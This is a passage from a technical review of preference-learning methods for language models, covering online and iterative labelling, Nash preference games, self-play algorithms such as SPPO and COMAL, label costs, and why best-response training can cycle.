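One of the fixed rules Melikidze and colleagues tested needs no annotation. It pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. The assumption is like SPIN's, except that the gap between the two models doesn't close during training. The researchers found that this rule worked well only for training with DPO.

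### Updating after every batch

The largest claimed saving comes from Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. Working at Google DeepMind, they trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with up to 200,000 labels and compared four schedules:

- *Offline* training collects all the labels on the starting model's answers, then trains the reward model and the policy once.
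- *Periodic* training stops after every 25,600 labels to retrain both models from the beginning, and uses the new policy to write the next answers. This is iterative preference learning.
- *Online* training updates both models after every batch of 64 labels.
- *Information-directed exploration* adds a rule for choosing which answers to compare.

The selection rule uses 100 small networks attached to the reward model that each predict a comparison's outcome slightly differently. The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, and the algorithm sends the pair on which the networks' predictions vary most for labelling. For a question about whether a passage was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative pair gave different verdicts.

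Performance in online training was known to improve for a while and then collapse. The policy learns from the signal $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$, where $p$ is the reward model's estimate of the chance that one of its answers beats another. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant to this signal, which reinforces every sampled answer slightly more, and performance no longer collapsed.

With all of these changes, the policy did as well after fewer than 20,000 labels as the offline version did after 200,000. At \$0.50 a label, that saves at least \$90,000. At the Skywork team's pace, the labelling would take 7 to 10 weeks instead of 67 to 100.

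Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold gain, with a million labels achieving as much as a billion. They based this on a curve fitted to each method's win rates and extended beyond the data. For offline training, the curve reaches 5,000 times the largest number of labels in the experiment. Unlike the tenfold gain, which was measured, the 1,000-fold gain depends on both curves keeping their shape over a range that nobody has tested.

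The labels in this experiment came from a simulator, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is much larger than the policy, and trained on real human feedback. It converts two rewards into a Bradley-Terry probability and draws the winner at random, so its labels are noisy, as human labels are. But it doesn't simulate circular preferences, annotator fatigue or disagreements between groups. The reward model also scored the finished policies, so a policy that learned to exploit its errors would look like one that had improved. The gain with real annotators might be smaller or larger.

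The online method is closer to a game than its name suggests. Its training signal is the probability that an answer beats another of the policy's current answers, minus one half, which is the payoff of a preference game that the policy plays against itself. Human labelling continues during training so that the judge stays accurate as the policy changes. The practical choice may therefore be more about how often to pay for new labels during a game than about whether to use one.

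### How cheaper labelling changes the saving

Suppose SSAPO's claim held for human labels, so that a game with 2,000 labels reached the quality that otherwise takes 60,000. At \$0.50 per label, the game would save 58,000 labels, or \$29,000. If better selection cut the requirement of 60,000 to one sixth, as in ActiveUltraFeedback, iterative learning would need 10,000 labels and the game would save 8,000, or \$4,000. If selection cut the requirement to one tenth, the game would save 4,000 labels, or \$2,000.

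These figures are only illustrative, because the reductions come from different models and from comparisons with weak baselines, and may not carry over. Some of the same techniques could also reduce the number of labels a game needs. Chu and colleagues report that choosing seed prompts that differ as much as possible from one another reduced the variation in performance by about 40% compared with choosing them at random. But a game that starts with 2,000 labels can save far fewer than a programme that buys 60,000.

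### A comparison at equal cost

None of these experiments compares a game with a label-efficient form of iterative learning. Chu and colleagues gave every method the same seed but collected no more labels from the same source for any of them. Asghari and colleagues varied the number of labels carefully, but all four of their schedules trained on newly collected labels, and none was a game designed to avoid them. Comparing results across the experiments doesn't help, because the models, prompts and judges differ.

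A fair test would start both methods from the same model and prompts and compare them at several equal budgets of human labels, say 2,000, 6,000, 20,000 and 60,000. Each method could use its budget however works best. Self-play might use all its labels at the start, on a seed or a judge, while iterative learning would spread them over rounds and choose its pairs carefully. The human effort behind any demonstrations would count against the same budget. Plotting quality against human labels would give a curve for each method, and the horizontal distance between the curves at any quality level would be the number of labels saved.

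The test would also need a version of the game with the opponent removed and everything else unchanged, including any language model that acts as a judge. SSAPO with $\epsilon = 0$ shows why this comparison is necessary, since it removes the opponent and most of the apparent benefit remained. Each version should be run several times, because single runs have produced differences that are hard to interpret.

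People would have to label the training data and judge the finished policies, and the judges would preferably be people who hadn't done the labelling. Measuring one win rate near 50% to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,070 independent comparisons, and measuring it to within 1 point takes about 9,600. For a game that trains on 2,000 labels, evaluation could therefore take more human judgements than training.

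## When an equilibrium argument justifies training without new labels

Nobody has run a comparison at equal cost, so much of the case for these games rests on theory. The usual argument is that a judge trained once on human labels can set the payoffs of a game between two policies, that this game has an equilibrium, and that training can continue without new labels until the policies reach it. Each step needs an assumption that may fail.

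### The preference game

In the preference game, two policies answer the same prompt, and each one's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer. Averaged over prompts, the payoff to a policy $\pi$ against a rival $\pi'$ is:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

If an answer counts as winning half the time against itself, the two players' payoffs always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum. It is also symmetric, because both players choose from the same policies and have the same payoff rule.

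A Nash policy is one that no other policy beats more than half the time. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* derives its existence from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Let $v$ be the highest win rate that a policy can guarantee against every rival:

$$v = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

1. By the minimax theorem, the order of the maximum and the minimum makes no difference, so $v = \min_{\pi'} \max_{\pi} P(\pi \succ \pi')$. The theorem applies because answers of limited length are finite in number and the payoff is linear in each policy's probabilities.
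2. Because the payoffs add up to 1, the expression in step 1 equals $1 - \max_{\pi'} \min_{\pi} P(\pi' \succ \pi)$. By symmetry, this is $1 - v$.
3. So $v = 1 - v$, and $v$ is one half.

The policy that achieves $v$ therefore wins at least half the time against any rival. In the circular example from Stackelberg learning, the Nash mixture of 50% A, 20% B and 30% C wins exactly half the time against each of the three answers.

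The proof covers all possible distributions over answers. A network with a fixed number of parameters may not be able to represent the right mixture for every prompt. If so, the best trainable model could fall short of one half.

When preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, the Nash policy gives the answer with the highest reward. The game then has the same solution as ordinary training against a reward model, so it can't save labels by reaching a better one.

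### Why one model can play both sides

The textbook way to find an equilibrium is to train two players against each other with a *no-regret* algorithm. A player's regret is the extra payoff it would have earned by using the best single policy in every round against the same sequence of opponents. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

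Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that a single model can play both sides of the game. Suppose two copies start from the same policy and use the same deterministic update rule. Since the game is symmetric, each copy faces the same opponent and has the same payoffs, so both make the same update and remain identical in every later round. The developer can therefore delete one copy and train the other against itself, which saves memory and avoids some of the instability of training two networks against each other.

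In the practical version, the policy produces several attempts, a judge compares them, and each attempt's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Swamy and colleagues tested this on simulated control tasks, such as steering a four-legged robot, and left language models to later work. In a small test with three options and circular preferences, their method came very close to the exact Nash mixture. A reward model trained on the same kind of preferences led the policy to choose a single option.

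These experiments do not test whether the method saves labels, because it queried a simulated preference function throughout training. With human judges, it would need new labels at every step. A learned judge may also make better use of noisy labels. When the researchers flipped some preferences at random, the reward-model version did noticeably better in some environments, and they suggest that fitting a model averages out the noise.

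### The argument for saving labels

The argument for collecting labels once and then relying on the game has four premises:

1. The judge's payoff equals human preference.
2. Each training phase comes close to a best response to the frozen partner.
3. The sequence of policies approaches the equilibrium.
4. The equilibrium is what people want.

A developer can partly check the second and third with the judge and enough computing power. The other two need evidence from people.

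### How errors in the judge carry over

A judge doesn't have to be perfect for its equilibrium to be useful. Suppose its estimate $\hat{P}$ differs from the true preference probability by at most $e$ on every pair of answers to every prompt. Let $\hat{\pi}$ be a Nash policy for the judge's version of the game. For any rival $\pi$:

$$P(\hat{\pi} \succ \pi) \;\ge\; \hat{P}(\hat{\pi} \succ \pi) - e \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} - e$$

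The first inequality holds because averaging errors of at most $e$ can't produce an error larger than $e$. The second holds because $\hat{\pi}$ is a Nash policy for the judge. A judge that is never wrong by more than 5 percentage points therefore gives a policy that wins at least 45% of the time under true preferences. If training stops early and some rival still wins 52% of the time under the judge, the guarantee falls by another 2 points, to 43%.

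The argument requires the judge's error to be small on *every* pair, but developers measure the average error on labelled pairs, which can be small even when some errors are large. Suppose a judge is exactly right except on pairs that include an odd answer Z. People prefer Z to any other answer only 5% of the time, but the judge predicts 60%. If Z appears in one labelled pair in a thousand, the average error is 0.055 percentage points, which no ordinary test set would reveal. Because the judge predicts that Z beats every other answer, the Nash policy always gives Z, and it loses 95% of its comparisons with any other answer.

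The guarantee depends on the average error when comparing the final policy's answers with its rivals' answers. Nobody has labelled those answers in advance, so sampling shift can remove the guarantee.

The usual remedy is a KL penalty. Suppose the reference policy gives Z once in 2,000 answers, and the judge rates all the other answers as equal. With $\beta = 0.1$, the Nash policy of the penalised game gives Z only 0.1% of the time. With $\beta = 0.01$, it gives Z 92% of the time. The penalty works if $\beta$ is large enough, but how large it must be depends on the judge's worst error, which is unknown.

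*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* offers another defence by arguing that a pairwise judge depends less than a reward model on which policy produced the labelled answers. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two thirds of the time. If the labelled answers are nearly all A or B, in equal numbers, the best-fitting reward model ranks A first. If they are nearly all B or C, it ranks B first, even though people's preferences are the same. Given enough labels, a pairwise judge learns the same probability of two thirds for each pair in both cases. The paper concludes that a developer can keep the pairwise judge from round to round and update it with new labels, whereas a reward model has to be learned again.

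This reasoning assumes unlimited data and a model that can fit it perfectly. According to the paper, with a finite dataset, a pairwise judge's accuracy still depends on how many labels it has for a given kind of answer. Pairwise comparison removes the distortion from forcing circular preferences onto a single scale, but it doesn't help with answers that people have rarely compared, which are the main reason for buying new labels each round.

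### Whether training finds a best response

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* also includes an experiment in which training against a frozen partner seems to have fallen short of a best response. The task was to summarise text, and every run started from the same fine-tuned model. One run trained only against a frozen copy of that model, another against its own current version, and several against blends of the two. PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, compared the results.

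The run trained against the frozen starting model beat that model 94.3% of the time. The self-play run beat it 98.3% of the time, although it had not trained specifically to do so. An exact best response does at least as well against its own partner as any other policy. The KL penalty and the use of a different judge for evaluation may each explain part of the difference. The first run may also have had little left to learn from its partner, because a policy that already wins almost every comparison gets nearly the same reward for all its answers.

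The equilibrium argument assumes exact best responses, but low regret would be enough. No-regret algorithms reach an equilibrium through many small improvements, without computing an exact best response. Alternating exact best responses can even be harmful, because it may produce a cycle. But the proofs for no-regret algorithms assume that the algorithm can adjust each answer's probability freely, while a training step on a language model changes the probabilities of many answers at once.

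The blended partners gave the best results in the summarisation experiment. A run whose partner gave the starting model one-eighth weight beat the self-play run 59.2% of the time and the run with the frozen partner 83.7%. The researchers used the same settings for all the game-based runs without tuning each one, and they present the experiment as an illustration of the method.

### Which policy approaches the equilibrium

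A proof of convergence may apply to a policy that the developer never uses. Swamy and colleagues' main theorem covers the average of the policies from all $T$ rounds. This average is within $2\,\text{Reg}(T)/T$ of the equilibrium, where $\text{Reg}(T)$ is the total regret. To use it, a developer would have to store every checkpoint and pick one at random for each prompt. Developers normally release the final policy (the last iterate), which can keep circling the equilibrium while the average converges.

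Nash-MD, the algorithm in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, has a guarantee for the last iterate. Its partner is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy:

$$\tilde{\pi}_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1-w}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{w}$$

In each round, the learner takes a small step towards answers that beat this blend, with a penalty for moving away from it. The weight $w$ is the step size times $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty in the game. With a suitable schedule of shrinking steps, the KL divergence between the game's Nash policy and the policy after $T$ rounds is at most:

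$$\frac{8}{\beta^2 (T+1)}$$

The bound falls to 0.1 after 79 rounds with $\beta = 1$ and after about 8,000 with $\beta = 0.1$. Practical training could be faster, since the bound is an upper limit and a round can be a single update. But the theorem assumes exact win probabilities and a separate adjustable probability for every answer, and no language model has those.

The limit is also the Nash policy of the *penalised* game, in which each player pays for its distance from the reference. Write $\pi^*_\beta$ for this policy. Rearranging the definition gives its win rate under the original preferences:

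$$P(\pi^*_\beta \succ \pi) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} + \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi^*_\beta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The Nash policy wins at least half the time against rivals that stay as close to the reference as it does. With $\beta = 0.1$, a Nash policy at a distance of 1 from the reference is guaranteed to win only 30% of the time against a rival at a distance of 3. The penalty protects against errors in the judge, but it also weakens the guarantee that no rival does better.

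Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, place DNO among the methods with a guarantee for the average policy, and list several newer ones with a guarantee for the last iterate. They measure the distance from equilibrium by the *duality gap*:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \succ \pi) - \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

If the strongest rival beats a policy 55% of the time, the policy wins at least 45% of the time against everyone and the gap is 10 points. A developer can estimate the gap without human labels by freezing the final policy and training a challenger against it. If the challenger wins 60% of the time, according to the judge, the gap is at least 20 points. A challenger's failure to win is weaker evidence about the gap, because the challenger may not have been trained well enough.

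### Whether people want the equilibrium

Even with a perfect judge and perfect training, the resulting policy would be only as good as the equilibrium. One argument for the equilibrium is that it is Smith consistent, which means that a Nash policy only gives answers from the *Smith set*, the smallest group of answers that each beat every answer outside the group by a majority. Suppose a Nash policy sometimes gave an answer from outside the set. Removing those answers and rescaling the probabilities of the rest would give a new policy that wins half the time when the old one answers from inside the set and more than half the time when it doesn't. The new policy would beat the old one, so the old one could not have been a Nash policy. If the old policy gave only outside answers, any answer from the set would beat it. With a KL penalty the property no longer holds, because every answer that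 the reference policy might give keeps some probability.

Swamy and colleagues also point out that if two groups of people have the same Nash policy, pooling their preferences leaves it unchanged. A developer can therefore reuse the first group's labels when adding the second group's, without losing that policy.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* also argues that the equilibrium reflects differences in people's preferences better than the highest-reward answer does. In its example, three groups are indifferent between most answers, but the first prefers B to A, the second prefers A to C, and the third prefers C to B. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, a reward model ranks A slightly ahead, so a policy that maximises reward always gives A. The Nash policy gives A and B 35% of the time each and C 30%. If the first group grows to slightly more than a third, the reward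 maximiser switches entirely to B, while the Nash policy's probabilities change by only a few percentage points.

But the Nash policy mixes answers here only because the preferences are circular. When one answer has a majority against every other, the policy gives that answer every time. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, show how badly this can serve users when a model offers them several answers to choose from. If 51% of users prefer A to B and 49% prefer B to A, the Nash policy always gives A, so further samples add nothing and 49% of users never see the answer they prefer.

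Their alternative is a game with $k+1$ players, where $k$ is the number of answers offered. Each player tries to produce an answer that a user would prefer to all $k$ of the others. In this example, with two answers, the equilibrium gives A 50.5% of the time, so two independent samples include a user's favourite about 75% of the time. Cai and Zheng prove that, for any single rival answer, a share $k/(k+1)$ of users will find one at least as good among $k$ samples from such an equilibrium, and that no method can guarantee a larger share. They also construct cases where the ordinary Nash policy's share stays close to one half however many samples it draws.

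This improvement has two drawbacks. A person, or a model that predicts the user's taste, has to choose among the answers each time. There is also no general proof that self-play reaches the equilibrium with more than two players.

Another possible goal is *preference matching*, where the policy gives each answer about as often as people would choose it. If 60% of people prefer A to B, a matching policy gives A 60% of the time, whereas the Nash policy always gives A. Adding a KL penalty makes the Nash policy less extreme but doesn't, in general, make it match people's preferences. If there are two answers and the reference policy gives them equally often, matching requires a penalty weight $\beta$ of about 0.25 when people split 60 to 40, 0.23 when they split 73 to 27, and 0.15 when they split 95 to 5, so no single $\beta$ works for all three splits.

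Matching is sensible for a request such as a poem, where people's tastes differ. For a factual question, it would give a wrong answer as often as people prefer that answer, and the Nash policy is clearly better if the majority is right. A developer who wants variety on some prompts and a single answer on others can't get both from the basic preference game.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a deeper objection, reported by Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models*. They argue that preferences oversimplify human values, which change over time and can't always be weighed on a common scale. Most of this objection applies equally to iterative preference learning. But changing values are a reason to collect new labels, because a game with a fixed judge can only approach the equilibrium of the preferences people had when they labelled the data.

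### End points with different guarantees

The preference game's equilibrium guarantees a win rate of at least one half against any rival, but not every two-player method does. SPIN's training stops when the policy exactly matches the distribution of the demonstrations. That policy wins half its comparisons against the demonstrations. If people prefer a rival's answers to the demonstrations 70% of the time, they also prefer the rival's answers to SPIN's 70% of the time.

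In a leader-follower equilibrium, the leader's guaranteed win rate can be below one half. In Pásztor and colleagues' version, randomizing among answers doesn't protect the leader, because the follower sees the chosen answer before replying. In their example with circular preferences, the leader can guarantee only a 40% win rate, while the Nash policy guarantees 50%. The follower can always tie by copying the leader's answer, so its revision wins at least half the time against that answer, but this guarantee doesn't extend to other answers.

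In other leader-follower games, the players' payoffs don't add up to a constant, so the equilibrium alone doesn't imply a win rate. SSAPO's follower, for example, shifts the gaps between implicit rewards rather than answering prompts, so a bound on the policy's regret in that game doesn't bound how often people would prefer its answers.

### How many labels it takes to know the payoffs

If the payoffs are known, training should end at an equilibrium. Learning the payoffs from people is a separate problem, and the minimax theorem does not establish how many labels that takes.

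Ye and colleagues analyse this problem for a dataset collected before training. Their algorithm first finds all the preference models that fit the labels reasonably well. It then chooses the policy that does best when both the rival and the preference model are the least favourable ones possible. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, this policy falls short of the equilibrium payoff in the penalised game by at most:

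$$4\sqrt{\frac{2\,C\,\log(M/\delta)}{n}}$$

- $n$ is the number of labels.
- $M$ is the number of candidate preference models, one of which must be exactly right.
- $C$ is the coverage coefficient. It compares a model's possible error on the Nash policy's answers, against the least favourable rival, with its error on the labelled pairs.

For a million candidate models, a 5% chance of failure and a shortfall of at most 0.05, the formula requires about 215,000 labels multiplied by $C$. This is a worst-case bound, and real training may need far fewer. The formula is still useful for seeing how the number of labels scales, since halving the permitted shortfall quadruples it and doubling $C$ doubles it.

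For $C$ to be small, the labels must cover the Nash policy's own answers and how they compare with whatever a rival might give, including answers that the starting policy rarely produces. From their equilibrium analysis, Ye and colleagues conclude that a fixed dataset is unlikely to be enough for a language model, and they recommend collecting more preference labels in rounds during training.

### Self-Play Preference Optimization

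Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, turned the preference game into a practical method for language models, SPPO. It starts from the same update as DNO, a penalised best response to the previous checkpoint $\pi_t$, with $\beta$ as the strength of the penalty. Rescaling the probabilities in this update involves the same kind of sum $Z(x)$ that DPO cancels by comparing two answers. SPPO instead replaces $\log Z(x)$ with the constant $1/(2\beta)$, which is correct if every answer has an even chance against the checkpoint. Training then fits each answer's log ratio to a target:

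$$L_{\text{SPPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)\right)^{2}\right]$$

An answer that wins more than half the time should become more likely, and one that wins less than half should become less likely. Because each answer has its own target, the loss discourages widening the gap between two answers while making both less likely, which is the weakness SPACE was designed to fix.

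Wu and colleagues prove that the duality gap of the average policy over $T$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves it. The proof requires exact updates and a $\beta$ proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, which keeps each step small.

The experiment was far from meeting these conditions. It ran for three rounds, used the last policy instead of the average, and set $\beta$ to 0.001. Suppose a checkpoint gives A and B equally often and people prefer A 70% of the time. A's win probability against the checkpoint is then 60%, so the loss sets a target of 100 for A's log ratio. That ratio can reach at most 0.69, when the policy always gives A. With such a small $\beta$, the policy that minimizes the loss is close to an exact best response in every round. Training presumably stayed stable because each round made only one pass through its prompts at a low learning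 rate, as with SPIN.

In each round, the policy generated five answers to each of about 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts. PairRM, the small pairwise judge used in several earlier experiments, estimated how often each answer would beat the others. The policy then trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Wu and colleagues also ran iterative DPO with the same prompts and judge, as well as iterative IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss with a fixed target gap. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

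| Method and model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.11% | 24.79% | 26.89% | 28.53% |
| Iterative DPO, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.11% | 23.81% | 24.23% | 22.30% |
| Iterative IPO, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.11% | 23.78% | 21.08% | 20.06% |
| SPPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.92% | 31.73% | 35.15% | 38.77% |

SPPO kept improving while the other two methods declined. Its lead over DPO may be partly due to tuning, since a separate three-round DPO run by the company Snorkel, with the same starting model and judge, reached 26.39%, about 2 points below SPPO. On the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard, SPPO's Mistral average rose from 65.74 to 66.75 in the second round and then fell to 66.40, while DPO's fell to 64.52.

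The results also show that the judge's payoff can differ from other measures of quality. PairRM ranked the third-round IPO model above the third-round SPPO model, but the IPO model scored more than 8 points lower on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. The IPO model's answers averaged 2,760 characters, compared with 2,163 for SPPO, and Wu and colleagues attribute PairRM's ranking to a bias toward long answers. A policy closer to PairRM's equilibrium could therefore be worse for users.

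Nobody labelled answers during the run. Wu and colleagues describe their method as using no outside supervision from GPT-4 or other stronger models, but PairRM had learned from datasets of human preferences, and those labels should be counted as part of the method's human labelling. Using PairRM alone to pick the best of 16 answers from the Mistral model before SPPO training raised the score from 17.11% to 22.45%, nearly half of SPPO's total gain.

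With five answers per prompt, the run needed judgements on about 600,000 pairs, which would cost \$300,000 at \$0.50 each if people made them. Iterative DPO used the same judge and needed no new human labels either, so 600,000 is not the number of labels the game saved. SPPO trained a better policy from the existing labels, but the experiment gives no estimate of how many new labels iterative preference learning would need to match it.

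## Why alternating best responses can cycle

A Nash policy always exists, but alternating best-response training may never reach it. If preferences are circular, each new policy can beat the one before it while the sequence keeps returning to the first policy.

### Three answers in a circle

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time. Training starts with a frozen partner that always gives A, so the exact best response is to give C every time. The developer copies this policy into the partner, and the next best response is B. The one after that is A, the partner's original answer, so the sequence C, B, A repeats for as long as training continues.

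Each new policy beats its frozen partner 80% of the time, so a developer who tracks only that win rate sees constant success. Successive policies win 80%, 20% and 50% of the time against the starting policy, and then the pattern repeats. Each policy has some rival that beats it 80% of the time, so none is better than the first. A high or rising win rate against the previous checkpoint is therefore not evidence of progress. Testing each new policy against several older ones would reveal the cycle by the second round.

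The Nash policy gives each answer a third of the time. For any policy that gives A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, the three answers have these win probabilities against it:

$$P(A) = 0.5 + 0.3(b - c), \qquad P(B) = 0.5 + 0.3(c - a), \qquad P(C) = 0.5 + 0.3(a - b)$$

### Fictitious play

In 1951 the statistician George Brown proposed *fictitious play*, in which each player responds to the average of all the opponent's past moves, not just the latest one. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that these averages approach an equilibrium in any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss.

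In the example, the first response to A is again C. The average partner is then half A and half C, and C is still the best response, with a 65% win rate. If the learner keeps its previous response when two tie, it chooses C for three rounds, B for the next six, A for the nine after that, and so on in ever longer runs.

| Policies in the average | Share of A, B and C | Win rate of the best response |
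|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 80% |
| 4 | 25%, 0%, 75% | 65% |
| 10 | 10%, 60%, 30% | 59% |
| 100 | 28%, 36%, 36% | 52.4% |
| 1,000 | 32.5%, 32.4%, 35.1% | 50.8% |

The average policy comes close to the Nash policy, but the newest policy never improves. Even in the thousandth round, it always gives the same answer, and a rival still beats it 80% of the time.

### Average-iterate and last-iterate convergence

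Training has *average-iterate convergence* if the average of all the policies so far approaches a Nash policy:

$$\bar{\pi}_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi_t$$

A training method has *last-iterate convergence* if its latest policy $\pi_T$ approaches an equilibrium without being averaged with earlier policies. In this example, only the average policy converges under fictitious play, which is a problem for a developer who deploys only the final model.

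Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) note in *COMAL* that serving every checkpoint to deploy the average can be highly inefficient, and they knew of nobody who had done so with language models. Averaging the checkpoints' parameters is more efficient, but it doesn't generally average their answer probabilities. A developer could also train one model to imitate answers sampled from all the checkpoints, but this requires another training run and introduces some imitation error.

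### Fixed and moving reference policies

A KL penalty can stop the cycle without averaging. Suppose the partner gives answers A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The answers' win probabilities against this partner are 0.53, 0.41 and 0.56, so the best response without the penalty is to give C every time. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that gives the three answers equally often, the penalised best response gives them about 34%, 30% and 35% of the time. Further rounds bring the policy to the even mixture.

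The rounds settle partly because $\beta$ is large. In this example, they settle only if $\beta$ is above about 0.17. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy cycles, giving A 90% of the time in the fourth round, C 89% in the fifth and B 88% in the sixth.

The penalty also works because the reference happens to be the Nash policy. If the reference instead gives answers A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the penalty still stops the cycle, but training with $\beta = 1$ settles close to the reference, at 51%, 28% and 21%. A rival that always gives C beats that policy 57% of the time.

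A developer can avoid this by resetting the reference to the latest policy, $\pi_t$, every round. If the partner is also a frozen copy of $\pi_t$, the round produces the update used in DNO and SPPO, which weights each answer according to its win probability against $\pi_t$.

Alternatively, the partner can change along with the learner until neither can improve, while only the reference stays frozen. The round then ends at the equilibrium of the penalised game, where the win probability is against the new policy instead:

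$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ \pi_{t+1} \mid x)}{\beta}\right)$$

A learner trained against a frozen partner overshoots because it moves towards answers that beat a policy it is already leaving. If the partner changes too, the new policy has to do well against itself. The table shows how often the strongest rival beats the policy after each round, starting from 50%, 30% and 20%. The penalised versions all use $\beta = 0.1$.

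| Training rule | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact best response, no penalty | 56% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Fixed, even reference; frozen partner | 56% | 58% | 64% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Reference reset each round; frozen partner | 56% | 64% | 68% | 76% | 62% | 79% |
| Reference reset each round; penalised game solved | 56% | 55% | 51% | 51% | 50% | 50% |

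When the reference is reset and the partner is frozen, a larger $\beta$ slows the outward drift but does not stop it. At $\beta = 1$, the strongest rival's win rate still rises from 56% to 58% in two rounds.

### COMAL

In each round, COMAL holds the reference fixed until training reaches the equilibrium of the penalised game, then replaces the reference with the resulting policy. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from a Nash policy to the current one never increases between rounds, and that the last iterate converges to a Nash policy of the original game. This holds for any positive $\beta$, so the penalty doesn't have to shrink over time.

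The theorem requires an exact solution in every round. A companion result bounds how long this takes when the learner plays against its current self in small steps. If the step size $\eta$ is at most $\beta/(\beta^2 + 0.5)$, each step multiplies the bound on the remaining distance by $1 - \eta\beta/2$. At the largest allowed step size, two steps more than halve the bound when $\beta = 1$, but halving it takes about 70 steps when $\beta = 0.1$. Each step needs fresh judgements on the current policy's answers.

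The theorem also assumes that some Nash policy gives every answer that the starting model might give. That is true in the three-answer example but hardly ever for a language model, because a language model gives some tiny probability to nearly any string of words, while a Nash policy never gives an answer that loses to all the others. COMAL may still converge in such cases, but the theorem doesn't cover them. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, need a similar condition to prove last-iterate convergence for an algorithm that has no penalty and uses the change in recent payoffs to anticipate the next ones.

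Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues first tested COMAL on a lopsided version of the three-answer game, where B beats A 90% of the time, C beats B 90% of the time and A beats C 80% of the time. The Nash policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. Exact best responses would cycle through the three answers equally often, but an even mixture of them isn't the Nash policy, because always giving C beats it 53% of the time. So averaging the checkpoints of a cycle doesn't, in general, produce the Nash policy. Fictitious play works because each new policy responds to the average of the earlier ones.

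In this game, iterative DPO jumped between policies that each gave a single answer almost every time. Iterative IPO and SPPO circled the Nash policy. INPO, a related method with a fixed reference policy, converged to a different policy, and only COMAL reached the Nash policy.

The results of the language-model experiment are less clear. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B for up to 42 iterations of about 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts each, or seven passes through the prompts. An 8-billion-parameter preference model judged both the training answers and the final comparisons. COMAL began as a copy of the INPO run with the weaker penalty. After two passes, when that run had stopped improving much, the researchers replaced COMAL's reference policy and increased the penalty. The table shows how often COMAL's best checkpoint beat each other method's best checkpoint.

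| Opponent | COMAL's win rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuned starting model | 74.5% |
| DPO, one round | 70.6% |
| IPO, one round | 68.8% |
| Iterative IPO | 55.9% |
| INPO, stronger penalty | 55.2% |
| INPO, weaker penalty | 51.3% |

The last figure corresponds to 413 wins in 805 comparisons, which is too close to half to establish a difference. COMAL kept improving until the sixth pass, whereas both INPO runs declined after the fifth. But the INPO run that led to COMAL kept its weaker penalty throughout, so the new reference may not be the only reason for COMAL's later gains.

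The experiment also doesn't show that the other methods were cycling. The judge ranked the best checkpoints of the four iterative methods in one consistent order. Iterative IPO fell behind as its answers grew rapidly longer, which looks more like a policy exploiting its judge than one cycling around an equilibrium. Even without a cycle, comparing models against a single old checkpoint can be misleading. The INPO model with the stronger penalty beat the starting model 77.0% of the time, more often than COMAL did, but lost to COMAL.

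### Magnetic Preference Optimization

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO; Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) also uses a reference, called the magnet, that stays fixed for a while and then moves. Each update penalizes moving away from the magnet, with strength $\alpha$, and moving away from the policy just before the update, with strength $1/\eta$.

In theory, if the magnet is fixed and $\eta$ is small enough, each update shrinks the distance to the penalised game's equilibrium by a factor of at least $1 + \eta\alpha$. Repeatedly replacing the magnet with that equilibrium and training again produces a sequence that converges to a Nash policy of the original game. Because it is hard to tell when training has reached each equilibrium, the practical version replaces the magnet after a fixed number of updates.

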